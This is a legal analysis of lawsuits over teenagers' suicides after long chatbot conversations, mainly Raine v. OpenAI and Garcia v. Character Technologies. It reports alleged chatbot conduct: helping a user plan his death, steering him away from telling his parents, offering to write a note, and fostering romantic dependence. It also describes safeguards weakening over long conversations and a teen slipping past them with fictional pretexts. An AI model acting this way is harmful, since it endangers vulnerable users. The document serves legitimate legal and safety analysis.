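The rise from December to April is the most damaging figure, since a fairly simple rule could have caught it. The confidence scores are less one-sided. More than half of the flags had a score of 50% or lower, and the tool gave a self-harm score of zero to the photograph Adam uploaded on his last night. A safeguard that looked at each message separately would have missed the photograph, though one that took account of the previous months might have caught it. It will also matter whether the scores come from OpenAI's records from the time or from someone running Adam's messages through the tool afterwards. In the second case, they show only what the software could have detected, not what it did detect while he was alive.

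The Raines say OpenAI was able to stop a conversation. ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, and it refused when Adam asked for a picture of a public figure, but it never ended a conversation with him about self-harm.

#### The release and the changed rules

The family say these defects arose because OpenAI was in a hurry. They allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. According to press reports the family rely on, OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, Altman allegedly overruled them. An employee later said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,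 resigned the day after the release, and Jan Leike, who helped lead research on controlling more powerful systems, left within days.

A rushed test is more relevant to the negligence claims than to strict liability, because a jury deciding strict liability would look at the model OpenAI released, regardless of how long the company spent testing it.

The rules are closer to the design itself. The Raines say that the 2022 rule made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce is narrower. It required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, and it defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A request for instructions would arguably fall under that definition, but a boy's message that he felt nothing after his grandmother's death would not.

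The later rules also contained more protection than the family's summary suggests. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. In February 2025 it still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines answer that the rules conflicted, because the model had to refuse harmful requests but also had to assume good intentions and could not ask users to clarify what they meant. If so, the model could have followed every rule and still given Adam some of the replies he received. If the replies broke the rules instead, the family can still argue that GPT-4o was defective because it did not reliably follow them.

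### A worked example of risk and utility

Suppose a company is considering a safeguard that ends a conversation after five self-harm flags in a week and shows the user how to reach a crisis line. The numbers in this example are invented.

The chatbot has a million users under 18, and in a given year 2,000 of them are in serious danger. The safeguard catches 80% of these, or 1,600 people. It also interrupts 1% of the other 998,000, causing 9,980 false alarms. Some of those users are writing a story or an essay about suicide, and others are worried about a friend. Although a 1% error rate sounds low, only about one in seven interruptions reaches someone in serious danger, because far more users are not in serious danger.

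In this hypothetical, the safeguard prevents four deaths a year but contributes to one, because someone in distress feels abandoned when the conversation ends. The calculation uses assumed values of $10 million for each life and $50 for each false alarm.

| Effect over one year | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Four deaths prevented | +$40 million |
| One death caused | −$10 million |
| Cost of building and running the safeguard | −$3 million |
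| 9,980 false alarms | −$0.5 million |
| **Net benefit** | **+$26.5 million** |

On these figures, leaving the safeguard out would be hard to defend. Doubling the false alarms would add only half a million dollars in costs and barely change the result. But if the safeguard prevented two deaths and caused two others, the company would be $3.5 million worse off with it. The crucial evidence would therefore be about what happens to people in danger after the chatbot stops replying.

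A real jury would have to decide which benefits count, though it wouldn't have to put a price on a life or fill in a table. OpenAI would probably want jurors to consider everything ChatGPT does, including helping Adam with geometry and Spanish. The Raines would answer that the safeguard would leave all of those uses in place, so the only benefit to count on OpenAI's side is whatever users would lose if the safeguard were added.

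Adam would have triggered this rule by April, when he had more than 20 flags a week, but not in December, when he had two or three. In the whole period, 23 of his flags had more than 90% confidence. If the company counted only those, he might never have reached five in a week.

### What an alternative design must show

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In practice, the company must have been able to use that design when it supplied the product, and the design must address the danger that caused the harm. It must also not cost too much, make the product much less useful or create an equally serious danger.

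Florida permits evidence of a safer alternative design but doesn't require it, and California juries weigh the feasibility of a safer design among other factors. Pariente was particularly worried about new products. She quoted a warning from Pennsylvania's supreme court that a strict requirement could exempt a novel product simply because nobody had yet built an alternative. Chatbots were novel in 2023. Even where the evidence is optional, a lawyer who can show the jury a workable safer version has a much easier case to explain.

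The Raines offer OpenAI's past practice as the alternative. They argue that the company could refuse to engage on self-harm because it had done so for nearly two years. The copyright refusals help them show that OpenAI could end a conversation, but not that it could accurately decide when to. A request for the full text of a named book is easy to recognise, and refusing one by mistake does little harm. It is harder to tell a suicidal teenager from a novelist, and a mistaken refusal could hurt someone who had just asked for help.

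The Raines quote another alternative from an open letter that a group of clinicians published in September 2025. The clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, and by directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This would avoid the abrupt silence in the worked example and address Garcia's complaint that no Character ever told her son to talk to a human being.

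### Testing safeguards over a whole conversation

A safeguard that works on a single message may fail in a long conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family allege that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single prompts, and that the model scored 100% in those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested the same model in conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%.

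In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to isolate one reason for such failures. They wrote nine scenarios with three community mental health support workers in London, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. In each scenario, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and lets slip five signs of distress. The researchers either put all five signs in the 21st message or spread them over the conversation, one every five messages. They also ran a version with no signs of distress.

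Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Spreading out the signs made almost no difference to what they expected. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. This is how often each model met the support workers' standard:

| Model | All signs in one message | Same signs spread out |
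|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

A model could score low without ignoring the user. When the signs of distress were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. Grok 4.3 did worse on this measure too, and it didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these conversations.

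Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies. A large bias towards the two models from its own maker, Anthropic, is unlikely, because the lead author checked 80 replies without knowing which version of the conversation they came from and agreed closely with the grades. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the models without the system prompts, safety classifiers and memory that companies add to their apps. The scripted user also couldn't react when a model asked how they were.

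The results show that safer behaviour was feasible in 2026, since two models kept most of their performance when the signs were spread out. They don't show that OpenAI or Character Technologies could have achieved this when Adam and Sewell were using their products. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues that tested GPT-4o itself. In simulated conversations of 15 turns, GPT-4o's replies referred to an indirectly expressed suicide risk only 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5. OpenAI evidently found a way to improve, but the Raines would need to show that that method was available before April 2025.

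The study is also closer to Garcia's case than to the Raines'. Sewell's last messages didn't mention death, so a system could have understood them only by connecting them with his earlier ones. Adam wrote about suicide openly, and the software flagged him hundreds of times. His parents' complaint is mainly about what OpenAI did with the flags.

### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a danger. A California appeal court confirmed this in *Cavers v. Cushman Motor Sales, Inc* (1979), a case about a vehicle that tended to tip over while turning. The judges approved a jury instruction that a well-designed product could be defective if the absence of a warning made it "substantially dangerous" to the user. The parents could therefore still argue for strict liability over missing warnings if a jury decides that a chatbot's humanlike personas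 or long memory are worth their risks.

#### What the company had to know

In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were known or that anyone could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The Raines say that OpenAI knew from its safety staff, outside experts and its own moderation tool that young users in crisis were at risk. They also point to its statement about long conversations, which OpenAI published four months after Adam's death. OpenAI said there that it had learned of the problem "over time", so the family will have to find out how much the company knew about it by April 2025.

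Chatbot makers can warn existing users more easily than makers of older products could, which helps the parents. Union Carbide could not put a new label on asbestos that builders had already sprayed on a ceiling, but OpenAI can show a notice to every user the next time they open the app. OpenAI would therefore have difficulty arguing that a danger was discovered too late to warn anyone.

The Raines say OpenAI should have warned of the risk of dependency, advised users against replacing human relationships with ChatGPT, told parents how to monitor their children, and admitted that its protections weakened in normal use. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not cover any of these points.

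#### Whether a warning would have changed anything

A plaintiff also has to connect the missing warning to the injury. Under Florida law, according to the Garcia order, the claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the product's existing warnings or already knew about the danger. Character Technologies' founders argued that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. They suggested that another warning would have made no difference if she never read them.

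Judge Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She held that it was enough for Garcia to allege that, if she had known about the app's dangers, she would have stopped Sewell from using it and could have sought other help for him.

It was enough to continue the case, but a jury would have wanted more evidence. Aubin testified that he would "more than certainly" have protected himself if he had seen a warning about asbestos, and the jury could judge whether to believe him. Garcia had some support for a similar claim. She and Sewell's father took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, so they were willing to act on what they knew. The therapist had blamed social media, and a clear warning might have led all three to suspect the app months earlier. But Sewell found the confiscated phone within five days, and the company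 could have argued that he would also have got round a ban on the app.

#### Whether the company owed the warning to the parent or the child

Conway's reasoning concerns what Garcia would have done, although her son Sewell used the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman asks whether Garcia ever used Character.AI in a way that would have exposed her to the warning she wanted. If it had appeared only on Sewell's screen, she might never have seen it. Goldman also finds it odd that Conway treated mother and son separately elsewhere, dismissing a claim for emotional distress because the alleged conduct had been directed at Sewell.

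Courts have already considered warnings that must reach someone other than the buyer. In *Aubin*, Union Carbide had sold its asbestos to other manufacturers and argued that it could rely on them to warn others of the danger. Pariente accepted that a supplier may sometimes do this, but only if it can reasonably expect the information to reach the people at risk. When the person at risk is a child, the warning reaches them but they may be unable to use it, and the person who could act on it is elsewhere.

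Garcia alleges that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. If so, a written warning telling him this might not have changed his mind. Makers of small toys face the same problem with toddlers, so they print the choking hazard on the box for parents. Character Technologies could likewise have warned parents in the app store listing, or required a parent's consent and sent the warning to that parent.

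The Raines avoid some of this difficulty by alleging both that a warning would have let them supervise or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT and that it would have made him more sceptical of the replies. The first claim is easier to believe, because they knew nothing of the conversations until they searched his devices after his death. Adam, by their account, had come to trust ChatGPT more than he trusted almost anyone, which makes the second claim harder to accept.

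## Negligence, causation and the misuse defence

The Raines also bring their design and warning claims in negligence, which requires duty, breach, causation and damage. They rely on the same facts as in strict liability, but the jury would judge OpenAI's decisions as well as the chatbot.

Proof of careful testing could defeat the negligence claims but not the strict liability ones. But the negligence claims would survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and they also cover conduct that has little to do with design. For example, a moderator who ignores an alert about a suicidal child is careless even if the alert system worked perfectly.

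In California, negligence and strict liability claims also have different rules of evidence. A plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might hesitate to make improvements that could be used against them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore try to use the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after Adam's death as evidence of a defect, but not of negligence. In federal court, where Megan Garcia sued, the rule covers both kinds of claim.

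Damage is the easiest element to prove when a child has died, though what parents can recover for it depends on the state. Florida lets the parents of a dead minor recover for their own mental suffering. California compensates parents for losing a child's companionship and support, but not for grief.

### Duty and the zone of risk

American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. The defendants in Garcia relied on this principle, arguing that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty.

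Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, accepted part of this argument. Under *Surloff v. Regions Bank*, a 2015 Florida appeal decision, a defendant who owes no legal duty isn't liable for another person's suicide. A defendant can take on such a duty by taking custody and control of someone, as a hospital does with a patient. Another Florida court explained that the hospital's duty comes solely from the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain them. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over an app aimed at minors was enough, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

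Conway found a duty on another basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a man was injured when his trenching machine hit an underground electric cable in an area the power company had marked as safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", which it called a zone of risk. A later decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Conway held that Garcia had met both conditions, because she had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. They therefore had to reduce the risk or make sure that someone took sufficient precautions.

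Conway applied *McCain* to a chatbot in only a few sentences and didn't explain how it fits with *Surloff*. One way to reconcile the cases is to read *Surloff* as protecting people who merely fail to prevent a suicide, and *McCain* as covering those who create the danger. Garcia makes both kinds of allegation. She says the app never directed Sewell to a human being, which is a failure to help, and that the company built personas that drew him into a romance, which is closer to creating a danger.

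The *McCain* court required only a general threat of harm at the duty stage and left the particular injury to the question of causation. The gap between the warning inside Google, that people might read too much into a language model's text, and a boy's suicide is therefore a matter for causation rather than duty. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected both sides to return to the duty ruling on summary judgment, when a judge considers the evidence before trial, but the companies settled before that stage.

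In California, the Raines can start from a broader rule. The state's Civil Code, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. It makes an exception for injured people who brought the harm on themselves, willfully or through carelessness, and OpenAI will probably rely on that exception.

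OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional, because they were not therapists and did not have the kind of special relationship with him that a hospital has with a patient. A chatbot that offers sympathy looks rather like such a counsellor, which helps OpenAI against the complaint that ChatGPT failed to get Adam to a doctor. The comparison is much less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, because the duty not to help someone plan a suicide does not depend on a special relationship.

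A company may owe less to people its users attack than to the users themselves. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Rinkerman lists the duty to identify likely misuse and badly motivated users among the core unresolved issues. OpenAI would find it difficult to claim the same lack of knowledge against the Raines, who allege that Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts many times.

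### Breach

To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty, a jury would consider what a reasonable company would have done with the information OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI says in its court filing that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, while the Raines say the company rushed the evaluation. Both could be right if the tests were thorough for single questions but hardly covered long conversations.

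The changes to the self-harm rules may be easier to judge as conduct than as design. Somebody at OpenAI decided in May 2024 that the model should stay in conversations about self-harm, and the parents' lawyers can question witnesses under oath about who made that decision, what risks they considered and whether anyone objected. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family say the purpose was to keep users engaged, and point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. A valuation can rise for many reasons, so emails about the rule would be much better evidence of motive. OpenAI might show that clinicians had advised it that a blunt refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling rejected.

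### Negligence per se

A plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute. This is called negligence per se. The usual example is a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The jury doesn't need to decide how a reasonable driver treats red lights because the legislature has already decided. The victim must belong to the group the statute protects and have suffered the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. In California, proving this creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

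Garcia relied on Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act, which makes it a crime for a person to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online when they know, or should know, that someone under 16 is watching. Character Technologies replied that she had alleged no simulated sexual activity. In the Garcia order, Conway said both sides had offered only conclusory statements about whether the role-play messages met the definition, and she let the claim continue.

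Goldman thinks she passed over several problems. Garcia would have had to show that the company had the intent the act requires. It is also unclear whether a text conversation can simulate sex as the act defines it, or whether the First Amendment allows a state to punish material that is sexual but not legally obscene. Sewell, at 14, was clearly in the protected age group. But the act targets sexual exploitation, so it fits a claim for harm caused by the messages themselves better than a claim for his death.

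Amaurie Lacey's family base their negligence per se claim on a California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* quotes a court motion that describes eight of the suits against OpenAI. According to the motion, three suits over adults' deaths rely on the same law, and one of them also alleges manslaughter. The motion doesn't list Raine among the negligence per se cases.

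Suicide is exactly the injury the legislature wanted to prevent here, but the word "deliberately" makes the claim difficult. An LLM can't commit a felony, and the Laceys would probably struggle to show that any employee knew of Amaurie's conversations at the time. They can argue that OpenAI deliberately chose rules that kept ChatGPT talking to suicidal users, but a company can choose such rules, even recklessly, without meaning to encourage anyone's death. If the claim fails for this reason, the family can still argue ordinary negligence, which doesn't require intent.

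### Factual and legal causation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend mainly on causation. Strict liability requires causation too, so a jury that finds the chatbot had no part in a death would reject both kinds of claim.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual question is usually whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrong. In a case against OpenAI, this means asking what would have happened if the company had acted carefully, not necessarily if ChatGPT hadn't existed. California juries ask whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The wrong doesn't have to be the only cause, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

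Legal causation, also called proximate cause, limits how far liability extends. A carmaker may be a factual cause of a robbery if the robber drove there in one of its cars, but no court would make the carmaker pay for the robbery. Judges and juries usually ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the kind of danger that made the conduct careless.

#### Suicide as a break in the chain

Courts traditionally regarded suicide as the dead person's voluntary act, and so treated it as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A careless driver whose victim became depressed and killed himself a year later would pay for the injuries but not for the death.

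The first of three main exceptions is for hospitals, jails and others with custody of a person, because preventing suicide is part of their job. Florida judges often treat this as a question of duty, as the *Surloff* rule shows.

The second exception applies when the defendant's wrong left the person unable to understand what they were doing or to resist the impulse. A California appeal court adopted this rule for negligence in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), where a widow said that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband. The court also recognised a third exception, under which defendants who meant to cause serious mental distress could be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could still control their actions.

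None of these exceptions fits the chatbot cases neatly. Neither boy was in anyone's custody, and nobody has shown that either company wanted to distress its users. The impulse exception is hard for the Raines to use because they describe months of conversations and planning, which OpenAI could cite as evidence that Adam remained in control. They could answer that he was 16 and getting worse, but they would probably need psychiatric evidence.

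The parents also have an argument that doesn't depend on the exceptions. A later act generally doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that very act. Someone who negligently leaves a toddler beside a pool can't blame the toddler for going in. OpenAI wrote rules about how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it plainly foresaw that some users would be at risk. The Raines also allege more than the emotional injury at issue in *Tate*. They say ChatGPT gave Adam practical help, which a jury could find easier to connect to his death than months of flattery.

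### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. An answer is the defendant's formal response to a complaint, in which it disputes allegations and can raise affirmative defences. These are reasons why it shouldn't be liable, or should pay less, even if the plaintiffs prove their case, and the defendant has to prove them. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes the following defensive arguments:

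- Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to the harm.
- He failed to heed warnings, get help or otherwise take reasonable care.
- Other people failed to respond to his obvious signs of distress.
- The terms of use limit OpenAI's liability.
- Section 230, the statute protecting online services from liability for other people's content, bars the claims.

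The article doesn't say whether OpenAI pleaded a free speech defence. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. This denial is not an affirmative defence, because the parents have to prove causation.

#### Earlier suicidal thoughts

OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that for several years before he used it, he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. This is the company's best evidence that he might have died anyway. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, doesn't respond to it directly in his statement in 1001rss.

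The family's reply has to come from their complaint and general tort law. A defendant is liable for all the harm it causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. For example, a driver who hits a man with brittle bones pays for every fracture the crash causes, but not for fractures the man already had. The Raines therefore need to show that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse or made him more likely to act on it. They allege that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold between January and April 2025. They also say that when Adam wrote in late 2024 that he found it calming to know he could kill himself, ChatGPT assured him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

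OpenAI's evidence can also be used against it. The company knows about Adam's earlier thoughts because he disclosed them to ChatGPT, so the more serious his history was, the more warning ChatGPT received. In the Habib case, the family say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, so OpenAI may be unable to use this defence but may also not face the argument that such a history gave it warning.

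#### The terms of use

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent, and barred everyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and from bypassing its safeguards. Under the terms, people also used ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and were not supposed to rely on its output as their only source of truth. Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking the rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

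In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A prohibition doesn't make misuse unforeseeable, since a company that forbids people to use its product for suicide has obviously thought of the possibility. The age rule is similar. The family say ChatGPT had stored Adam's age as 16, which would have given OpenAI some means of noticing that he might need consent.

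The limitation of liability is also weak because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a minor's heirs can do so if the minor dies. Adam's parents are claiming for their own losses too, and being related to a user doesn't mean they agreed to the terms.

#### Evading the safeguards

OpenAI says Adam tried to get around ChatGPT's guardrails. His parents acknowledge that he sometimes gave harmless reasons for his questions, such as saying he was "building a character", but they say this shows how easily the safeguards failed. If a teenager could get past a safeguard with a single sentence, a jury might blame the company for relying on it, especially since OpenAI had instructed the model to assume good intentions.

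The misuse defence is stronger for messages in which Adam disguised his purpose than for those in which he didn't. According to the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he told ChatGPT the truth in their last conversation, and it thanked him for "being real about it". If that account is accurate, ChatGPT was not responding to a pretext at that point. The parties would therefore need to match each harmful reply to what Adam had said before it, because a pretext he gave in March can't explain how ChatGPT replied when he was open about his purpose in April.

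#### More than 100 directions to seek help

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson replied that ChatGPT also "counseled Adam away from telling his parents" about his thoughts. He said that ChatGPT gave Adam a pep talk and offered to write a note in the last hours of his life, and that OpenAI had no explanation for those hours.

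The family count 213 occasions on which Adam mentioned suicide. If ChatGPT directed him to seek help about 100 times, it failed to do so for roughly half or more of those mentions. The timing of the directions could matter more than the total. Directions given on the last night would be important evidence for OpenAI, but those given in December would do little to excuse a harmful reply in April.

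OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. A full transcript would show how the help messages related to the alleged discouragement.

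#### Sharing the blame

Most of these arguments could reduce OpenAI's liability without ending it. Juries in California and Florida can divide fault by percentage. If a California jury put 70% of the fault on Adam, his parents could still recover 30% of their damages. In Florida, a plaintiff in the same position would probably recover nothing, because since 2023 the state has generally barred people from recovering damages if they are more than half responsible for their own harm. A jury would judge a teenager by the care expected of someone of the same age and experience, which should reduce the share of the fault it assigns him.

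OpenAI's claim that other people missed "obvious signs of distress" may be directed partly at Adam's parents. If a jury agreed, it could reduce their award. But the argument could also hurt OpenAI, because its software allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, while his parents knew nothing of the conversations.

### Two hypothetical records

Two hypothetical 16-year-olds each had suicidal thoughts before they started using a chatbot. Each mentioned suicide to it 40 times and died five months after starting.

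In the first record, the chatbot always responds by giving the boy a crisis line number and urging him to tell a parent. It never gives him harmful information. He doesn't call or tell anyone. In the second record, the girl writes that she will tell her mother that evening. The chatbot replies that her mother wouldn't understand and that it would be better to keep this between the two of them. She stays silent and dies a few days later.

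The first company is probably much safer, mainly because of duty and breach rather than causation. The boy's parents could argue that after ten or twenty ignored messages, a careful company would have realised the messages weren't working and contacted an adult. Suppose there is a 90% chance that his parents would have read an alert and a 70% chance that they could then have prevented his death. Together these give a 63% chance that he would have lived, which meets the more-likely-than-not standard. Duty and breach would be harder to prove, because the parents would have to persuade a court that a company must report a teenager's private conversations to his family, despite the risk that he would stop confiding in anyone or that his home was the problem.

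The carelessness is much easier to see in the second record, because no sensible company wants its chatbot to talk a suicidal child out of telling her mother. But her parents would have to show that she meant what she wrote. If there was an 80% chance that she would have told her mother and a 70% chance that her mother could then have saved her, the combined chance is 56% and the claim succeeds. If the first chance was only 60%, the combined chance is 42% and the claim fails. In medical cases, courts in Florida and California have refused to award damages for the loss of a less-than-even chance of survival, so the family would probably recover nothing at 42%.

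Jurors would look at whether the girl had confided in her mother before, how definite her plan was, and what her mother did in earlier crises. They wouldn't multiply percentages like this, and no expert could supply such exact figures. The help messages in the first record would also matter, because they support the company's case that it acted with care but show that its system detected the danger 40 times. The company could therefore hardly call the death unforeseeable.

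Adam's record, as the two sides describe it, has elements of both. His parents' best evidence of causation is the exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly told him not to leave a sign for someone to find. That exchange resembles the second record because Adam described a specific step that might have brought help. He had also told ChatGPT that he lived mainly for his family, so a jury could think it especially harmful to steer him away from them. OpenAI can respond that he had many other chances to tell his family and that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to get help.

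Sewell's record is harder to classify. On Garcia's account, Character Technologies couldn't point to a hundred messages directing him to help. But the messages quoted in the Garcia order don't show a persona dissuading him from confiding in his parents about suicide. Garcia's best evidence would be the last exchange, in which the persona asked him to come home, and the preceding months, when he had learned to treat its requests as real.

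### California's limit on blaming the AI

A company might also argue that the chatbot acted on its own. Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this argument after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02.

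Assembly Bill 316 added *section 1714.46* to California's *Civil Code*. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

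The change is smaller than it may sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the legislation database AGORA lists evidence about the comparative fault of others as also allowed.

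AB 316 therefore leaves most of OpenAI's reported answer in Raine untouched. The company blames Adam's use of ChatGPT, his history and the people around him, and the law allows all of those arguments. The law could matter more if OpenAI argued that nobody had programmed a particular reply. OpenAI could still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the reply, but not that it bears no responsibility because the model produced the reply on its own. Both arguments may rely on the same engineer's testimony about how unpredictable an LLM is, and a judge would have to tell the jury to consider that testimony for the first argument but not the second.

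The statute may not apply to every case in the coordinated proceeding. Adam and Amaurie died and their families sued before it took effect. California courts usually presume that a new law doesn't change the legal consequences of past events, though they often apply new rules about how trials are conducted to pending cases. OpenAI could argue that removing a defence would change those consequences. The Habib family sued in October 2026, more than nine months after the law took effect.

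## Claims against Google and individual executives

Throughout Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Google has said that Character.AI belonged to another company. Because Google did not run the app, proving the app defective would not by itself make Google liable. Garcia needed one legal theory that connected Google to the app and another for the two founders of Character Technologies.

### How Google became a defendant

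The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were engineers at Google, where they had worked on chatbots since as far back as 2017, according to Garcia's complaint as described by Insurance Journal (2025). They developed LaMDA, a language model that learned from human dialogue and stories and could hold an open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked Google to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left instead. The Garcia order, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives these dates:

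| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | The founders leave Google and form Character Technologies |
| Autumn 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public on the web |
| April 2023 | Sewell Setzer starts using it |
| May 2023 | Character Technologies begins using Google's cloud computing services |
| February 2024 | Sewell dies |
| August 2024 | Google licenses the model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehires the founders |

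As part of the August 2024 deal, Google also hired several other key employees and gave up a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Shazeer now co-leads Google's Gemini model, and De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

The licence came five months after Sewell died, so it can't have contributed to his death. It also gave Google the use of Character Technologies' model, not the reverse. Garcia uses the deal mainly to show how close the companies were. She alleges that the founders set up their company to get round Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and then returned to Google, leaving a shell behind.

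Google argued in a court filing, quoted by Insurance Journal, that its supposed roles as investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Google says it has only a licence and no ownership stake. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Law360 that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it".

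Before the ruling, Sheila Leunig, a lawyer who advises AI startups, thought Garcia would have to show that Google was running Character.AI. Judge Conway did not require that and let the claims against Google continue on two theories under which a company can be liable without controlling the finished product.

### Component-part manufacturer liability

If a car crashes because its brakes were badly made, the brake manufacturer can be liable even though another company built the car. In Florida, a component maker is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating its part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A company that merely supplies a non-defective part is generally not responsible for what its customer does with it.

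Google argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in Character.AI. Conway partly agreed. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public, she wrote, then Google had not supplied a component. Conway cited a case about brand-name drug companies, which had not supplied a component to a generic manufacturer merely because it copied their label. But she found that Garcia had alleged more than this. The Garcia order accepted these allegations as sufficient:

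- The model underlying Character.AI originated at Google, where the founders first built it.
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development.
- Google provided cloud infrastructure that Character Technologies needed to build and maintain the app.
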